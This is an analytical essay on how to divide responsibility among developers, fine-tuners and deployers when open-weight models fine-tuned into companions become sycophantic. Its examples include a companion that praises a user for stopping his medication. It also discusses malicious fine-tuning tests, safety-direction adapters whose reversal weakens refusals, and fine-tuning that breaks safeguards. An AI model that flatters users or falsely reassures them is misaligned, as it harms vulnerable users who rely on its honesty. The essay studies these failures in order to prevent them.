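The rules don't mention foreign providers, and Latham & Watkins considers them unlikely to apply to services run from outside China. A California startup that offers Americans a companion based on Qwen would therefore probably be subject only to American law, even though a Chinese company trained the original model.

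## How should responsibility be divided?

Existing law mostly holds the company that runs an app responsible for it, even if that company didn't change the model. A fair division must separate four things people call responsibility: causing a harm, being to blame for it, owing compensation and having a duty to prevent it. The evidence on traits supports assigning these to different parties. The company that runs the app should test the finished product and be the first to compensate injured users, and everyone who changes a model should disclose what they did. The original developer should find out before release how easily ordinary fine-tuning makes its model flatter people.

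### The problem of many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson (1980) described a "problem of many hands" in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. He argued that the usual responses, blaming whoever is at the top or the institution as a whole, distort what responsibility means. He preferred to ask what each official caused and whether they acted willingly, and then to judge their excuses.

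The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software in 1996 and added three more obstacles to accountability: developers treat bugs as inevitable, people blame the computer, and software companies own their products while disclaiming liability for them. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, argue that machine learning makes these obstacles harder to overcome. A startup whose companion app flatters users could use all four as excuses by pointing to the hobbyists, calling flattery a flaw of every language model, blaming "the AI" and citing an "as is" license.

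Each party also sees only part of the chain. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) calls this limit the "accountability horizon". The startup may know who quantized its model but not who wrote the role-play dialogues. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (2022), Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 people who build AI and found that they often considered ethical questions outside their power, ability or responsibility. A summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute traces this attitude to modular design. Engineers can use a component without knowing how it works, so nobody has all the knowledge they would need to feel responsible. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes the result as a "nobody's fault" environment.

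*No One to Blame* (2026) is more pessimistic, listing nine conditions that prevent accountability, including supply chains that cross company boundaries and failures that nobody can trace to a cause. Accountability is more achievable for trait shifts in public models, because anyone can compare a derivative with its parent. Cooper and colleagues also regard tracing harm through pretrained models as a solvable technical problem.

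### What "responsible" can mean

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, most accounts of moral responsibility require that a person's actions helped cause the outcome, that the person could have known the likely consequences, and that the person was free to act differently.

Causation alone rules out almost no one as a responsible party. The man in Lyon had a stroke after his AI companion praised him for stopping his medication. If the companion would have warned him had the hobbyist never fine-tuned the model, then the hobbyist helped cause the stroke. But so did the startup that chose the model, and so did Meta, since the companion could not have existed without Llama.

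Blame also requires fault. A hobbyist who saw the model endorse dangerous plans and published it anyway is to blame for the resulting harm, but one who had no reason to suspect a problem is not, even if the harm is the same.

Someone who did nothing wrong can still owe compensation. The startup may have to pay the man's €80,000 in losses even if it took every reasonable precaution, because otherwise he would bear them himself. Cooper and colleagues note that a society may choose whom to hold accountable for a harm based partly on who can pay or explain what happened.

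A duty to prevent harm exists before anyone gets hurt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a programmer who wrote software to raise and lower an X-ray device. The programmer never considered that a patient might be underneath, and the device crushed one when a technician lowered it. The software did what the assignment required, much as the hobbyist's fine-tune produced an affectionate character.

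Compensation has to add up to the loss. If the loss is €80,000 and the startup pays €60,000, others owe only €20,000. Blame and preventive duties have no fixed total, so two parties can each have a full duty to test the same model. Nissenbaum warned that once a court finds someone to pay, everyone else may feel they are no longer responsible.

### Who should carry the main burden?

The original developer knows the most about the model and has the training data and intermediate checkpoints. It also gains customers and influence when many people build on its model. Fixing a fault before release protects every derivative at once.

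The best objection to holding the original developer responsible is that it can't see, stop or undo what other people do with the weights. If it had to answer for every derivative, it might stop releasing models, and nobody could make fine-tunes like Microsoft's less censored version of DeepSeek-R1. This is a reason not to make the developer answer for everything, but it doesn't excuse flattery that was already in the released model, or effects of ordinary fine-tuning that the developer could have predicted. Because the developer can't recall the model, it also has more reason to check it before release.

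The fine-tuner seems the obvious person to hold responsible for a trait that changed after release, because they made the change, knew its purpose and had both versions on their computer. But a hobbyist earns nothing from a free fine-tune, and the result depends partly on luck. The same warmth training barely affected one model's accuracy on plain questions and badly damaged another's, and data that contains no sycophancy may still increase it. Fine-tuners can reasonably be excused for not predicting the result, but they should still say that the model is untested, which takes one sentence. Companies that sell fine-tunes also can't use a lack of income as an excuse.

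The deployer chose the model, hears from users and can withdraw the product the same day. It is also the only party that can test the model with the prompt and settings its customers get. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) therefore identifies deployers of modified models as the parties liable under the EU's product liability directive.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues instead that it makes little sense to hold one member of a supply chain responsible for the whole. Suppliers often keep what they know about risks to themselves, and some risks arise only when several companies' components interact. Both points are correct, but a deployer can measure whether a model flatters users without knowing why it does, and problems that appear only in the finished product should be tested for there. A more serious worry is that upstream parties will have little reason to improve if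 the deployer is always held responsible. That is a reason to give them duties of their own, even if the deployer carries the largest share.

### Four criteria and five cases

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes dividing responsibility by each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. The test below uses four similar criteria: whose action produced the effect (*causation*), who could have expected it (*foreseeability*), who could have prevented or stopped it (*control*), and who gained from it (*benefit*).

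| Case | Causation | Foreseeability | Control | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training for warmth produces false reassurance | Fine-tuner | All three | Fine-tuner, then deployer | Deployer |
| A derivative inherits flattery unchanged | Developer | Developer and deployer | Developer, then deployer | Developer and deployer |
| An anonymous hobbyist publishes an untested merge | Hobbyist | The risk, but not its size | Hobbyist, then deployer | Deployer |
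| A system prompt causes the damage | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer |
| Training for candor upsets users | Fine-tuner | Fine-tuner and deployer | Fine-tuner, then deployer | Users and deployer |

**Warmth that became false reassurance.** The hobbyist caused the shift, but the startup made the money. How much blame the hobbyist deserves depends partly on what was known at the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a programmer who released an early computer worm that copied itself much faster than expected. It was debatable then whether this was negligent, but nobody would accept the excuse today. Similarly, a hobbyist could reasonably have been surprised by the effect of warmth training before the Oxford team published its results in 2025. Someone who now advertises a warm model as equally accurate without testing it has a much weaker excuse.

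If the released model already flattered users, a paired test would show no shift. That clears the fine-tuner of causing the problem but doesn't show whether the original level was acceptable. Although the developer caused the flattery, only the deployer can protect users after release. Most of the blame belongs to the developer if it hid a serious tendency to flatter, but much of it moves to the startup if the model card described the tendency clearly and the startup used the model for lonely users anyway.

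Nobody could have predicted the untested merge's exact flattery score from its parent models, but anyone could have foreseen that uncertainty, so the person who made the merge is somewhat to blame for publishing it without a warning. Blaming them has little practical value if they are anonymous, because accountability requires someone who can be made to explain and, if necessary, pay. A startup that builds on a model whose maker can't be traced gives up the chance to share responsibility with that maker, so it should take on the maker's share itself.

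**The harmful system prompt.** All four criteria point to the deployer if there is only one deployer. But a company that hosts the model may add its own instructions before the startup adds more. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each organization can see only its own contribution. If the host tells the model to keep replies short and the startup tells it to be constantly encouraging, each instruction might be harmless alone, but together they could leave no room for the warning about rent. Testing the model with each prompt alone, with both and with neither would reveal this, but only if the host and the startup cooperate.

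**The candid fine-tune.** Suppose a companion tells the woman with the bakery about the missing rent, and she cancels her subscription in tears. The fine-tuner caused her distress and could have expected and avoided it, but did nothing wrong, because the information was true and she needed it. The criteria establish who is responsible for an effect, but someone still has to judge whether the effect was wrong. Suppose instead that a fine-tune told a grieving man, unprompted, that his father would have lived if he had called an ambulance sooner. This would also be truthful, but it would be wrong to volunteer a painful fact he could no longer use.

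This case also shows the danger of judging models by complaints. Upset users complain immediately, but users who receive false reassurance may never learn that it was false. If regulators or platforms counted only complaints, fine-tuners would be less likely to be held responsible if they made their models flatter people.

The criteria conflict less if each is used to answer a different question. Causation and foreseeability help decide who is to blame. Control is the best guide to who should prevent harm, although *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) warns that people may then ignore harm outside the components they control. Benefit is a good reason to make the deployer compensate users first, since a company that profits from a risk shouldn't leave its customers to pay for it.

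### What to ask of a developer before release

A developer can learn something about future derivatives of its model by making a few itself. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (August 2025) describes how the company fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible. OpenAI trained the model on tasks related to creating biological threats, for which it gave the model a web browser, and also trained it to solve hacking exercises.

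The modified models were less capable than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its "High" level in both areas. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might have slightly increased what people could do in biology, but it didn't substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

A test for traits would need a different kind of fine-tuner. The biology test imitated an expert trying to cause harm, whereas most people who make a model more flattering aren't trying to. The developer would therefore try ordinary recipes:

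- affectionate role-play dialogues
- general conversations rewritten to sound warmer
- preference training on users' thumbs-up ratings
- programming examples, for comparison
- quantization to 4 bits, with no further training

The developer would repeat each training recipe with different random choices, because sycophancy sometimes increases in only a few runs. It would then run the paired test on every version and publish the results, such as a finding that role-play training raised errors in replies to sad users by 13 points. A startup choosing between two releases could pick the one whose accuracy held up better.

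No set of fine-tuning recipes can cover everything fine-tuners will do. The developer might also choose mild recipes, so an outside tester should select some of the set. A bad result needn't stop the release. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with models people could already use, and the same comparison makes sense for traits. If existing models become just as flattering after the same training, a warning is more proportionate than withholding the weights.

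It would be unreasonable to require developers to release a model that nobody can make more flattering. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples broke leading methods for removing hazardous knowledge from a model. There is little reason to expect a tendency such as candor to be easier to protect. Even if such protection worked, it might also hinder fine-tuners who wanted to make the model more candid.

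### Could the developer supply a repair?

In their audit of public fine-tunes, Han and Takahashi also tested a repair that needs no further training. They ran harmful and harmless prompts through the original chat model and averaged its internal activity for each group. The difference between the averages gives a direction, v, associated with safe behavior. They then changed certain tables of weights, W, in the derivative by

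ΔW = λ v (vᵀW).

This strengthens the part of each table's output that lies along v and leaves the rest unchanged. With λ = 0.2, that part becomes 20% stronger. The main version calculates a separate direction for each layer and stores all the changes as an adapter. One adapter works for every derivative of the same release. For the smallest models, a single processor can calculate the directions in one or two minutes.

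The table shows the average change in points after the repair. Positive numbers are improvements.

| Derivatives of | Safety | Resisting cyberattack requests | Accepting harmless requests | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | +3.5 | +9.0 | −1.9 | +0.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.3 | +3.9 | −4.4 | +1.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +5.6 | +3.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 |

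Every group became safer by majority vote of three AI judges, but also refused more harmless requests. The small Llama models ended up safer on average than Meta's own chat model. Their overall average rose by 2.3 points, recovering about 55% of what they had lost, but three of the eight got worse overall. The Qwen3.5-27B group's overall average fell slightly. The gains are uncertain because some disappeared or reversed when only one judge counted. In a few replies, the judges' label changed even though the opening words hardly did.

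Some side effects come from the choice of harmless prompts. When Han and Takahashi replaced their harmless prompts with ordinary instructions, the overall change for Vikhr-Instruct went from −1.8 points to +0.5. An older method, RESTA, produced the same average gain in the small Llama group and made the models refuse slightly fewer harmless requests. Reversing the sign of such an adapter weakens refusals, so it can also do damage.

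A developer could try the same method for candor by comparing its model's activity when the model corrects a user and when it gives in. The earlier work on persona vectors makes this plausible but also suggests that the model could lose some general knowledge.

A candor adapter could contradict users who are right, which would be the equivalent of refusing harmless requests. Any test of it would therefore have to include users with correct beliefs as well as mistaken ones. The adapter might also make the companion colder, which the startup wouldn't want. It couldn't repair the general loss of accuracy in the warmth experiment, because making a model more willing to disagree doesn't make it more accurate.

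The audit didn't measure flattery, so it is unknown whether a candor adapter would work. If it did, it would suit the division of roles. The developer could publish it once without knowing who had changed the model, and each deployer could attach it, test the result and remove it if it made things worse.

### Proposals for shared duties

The most detailed recent proposal is a framework by Tse and colleagues. Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, published it in November 2026. Tse and colleagues write that nobody has settled who is responsible when people modify an open-weight model for harmful purposes, and they leave the question open.

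Instead, the framework assigns responsibilities to every party. Developers should test for the worst that modified versions could do, document the model and consider releasing it in stages. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, letting selected security partners evaluate the model before it published the weights. Companies that adapt, host or deploy models should have internal safety procedures suited to their role, because the developer's procedures don't cover them. Hosting platforms should help with monitoring and access controls. The framework draws on a similar division by the Partnership on AI, and on a Chinese standards committee's call for developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules and tell users about risks.

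These duties fit trait shifts better than the framework's scope does. The open question concerns people with harmful purposes, but the hobbyist with the role-play dialogues had no such purpose. The framework recognizes that harmless fine-tuning can weaken safeguards and that a flaw in one release can spread to many products. But it applies to models near the frontier and recommends only simplified tests and self-governance for those well below it. That makes sense for biological weapons, where danger depends on capability, but less sense for flattery, because an eight-billion-weight companion can falsely reassure a user as easily as a much larger model can.

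Other proposals place more weight on how a model reaches people or on who should pay. In *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, Brown (2023) argues that the division of duties should depend partly on how a developer releases a system. This supports asking more of open-weight developers before release and less afterwards. The legal site Jotwell's review of Cobbe and colleagues' paper notes that the problem of many hands has led some scholars to favor strict liability or enterprise liability, which treats related businesses as one. Enterprise liability could work for companies that built a product together, but it seems a poor fit for the startup and the hobbyists in the imaginary chain, who have never met.

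### A division by duty

The parties can divide the work as the table shows before anyone settles who is to blame. A party with two roles has both sets of duties.

| Duty | Original developer | Fine-tuner | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Tries ordinary fine-tuning before release and publishes a standard test set | Runs the paired test if the model is sold or widely downloaded | Tests the finished product before launch and after every change |
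| Disclose | Describes known flattery and how easily it grows | Names the parent, the data, the intended persona and what is untested | Tells users about known problems and reports them upstream |
| Monitor | Accepts reports and publishes warnings or corrections | Updates the model card when someone reports a problem | Reviews complaints and sample conversations, and withdraws the model if necessary |
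| Compensate | Pays a share if the release was defective or it hid a known fault | Pays a share if it sold a defective model or misled people | Pays injured users first, then seeks a share from others |

Disclosure is the least burdensome duty, so it should apply to everyone. Chae and colleagues point out that a model card can pass on information but can't allocate responsibility between developers and the people who build on their work. The card should still count as evidence. If a fine-tuner honestly wrote "I ran no tests for flattery," the startup had a reason to run some, and if it ignored that sentence, it can hardly claim that the model's flattery was a surprise.

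Monitoring is harder because conversations with companions are private. A deployer could review only conversations that users agree to share, or run the paired test every month without user data. The test would miss problems that develop over weeks of chatting, so it can't fully replace listening to users.

Testing might cost the startup roughly $530. Running the 3,400 conversations in a paired test would cost $30 if they took ten hours on a rented processor at $3 an hour. Having three people each label 200 replies would cost $500, at two minutes per reply and $25 an hour. The total is about 1% of one month's revenue for a startup with 5,000 subscribers paying $10 a month, but almost 18% for one with 300 subscribers. A very small startup might therefore use only questions with definite answers, which need no human labels, until it grows.

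Startups could reduce the cost further by sharing tests. If ten startups use the same fine-tune, one shared test costs $530, compared with $5,300 for ten separate tests. They could pay the hobbyist or an outside tester to run it, and each startup would then need only a shorter check with its own system prompt.

A small original developer could also afford the tests before release. Four training recipes, run three times each, make 12 fine-tunes. If each takes 30 processor-hours to train and test, and testing the quantized copy takes ten, the total is 370 hours, or $1,110 at the same price. Training a model like Llama-3.1-8B from scratch would take about 500,000 hours on processors that perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and would cost $1.5 million. Computing for the trait tests would add less than 0.1% to that cost, though people would still have to write the questions and check some of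 the answers.

Compensation is the hardest duty for a small deployer to meet, because one serious injury could cost more than the company is worth. Compulsory insurance would protect users better than a right to sue a bankrupt startup. If an insurer expected one $500,000 claim a year for every 200 companion apps, each app's share would be $2,500 before the insurer's own costs. That is almost a month's revenue for the startup with 300 subscribers. An insurer could charge less for a product with good paired results, which would give the startup a financial reason to test for flattery even if its customers enjoy being flattered.
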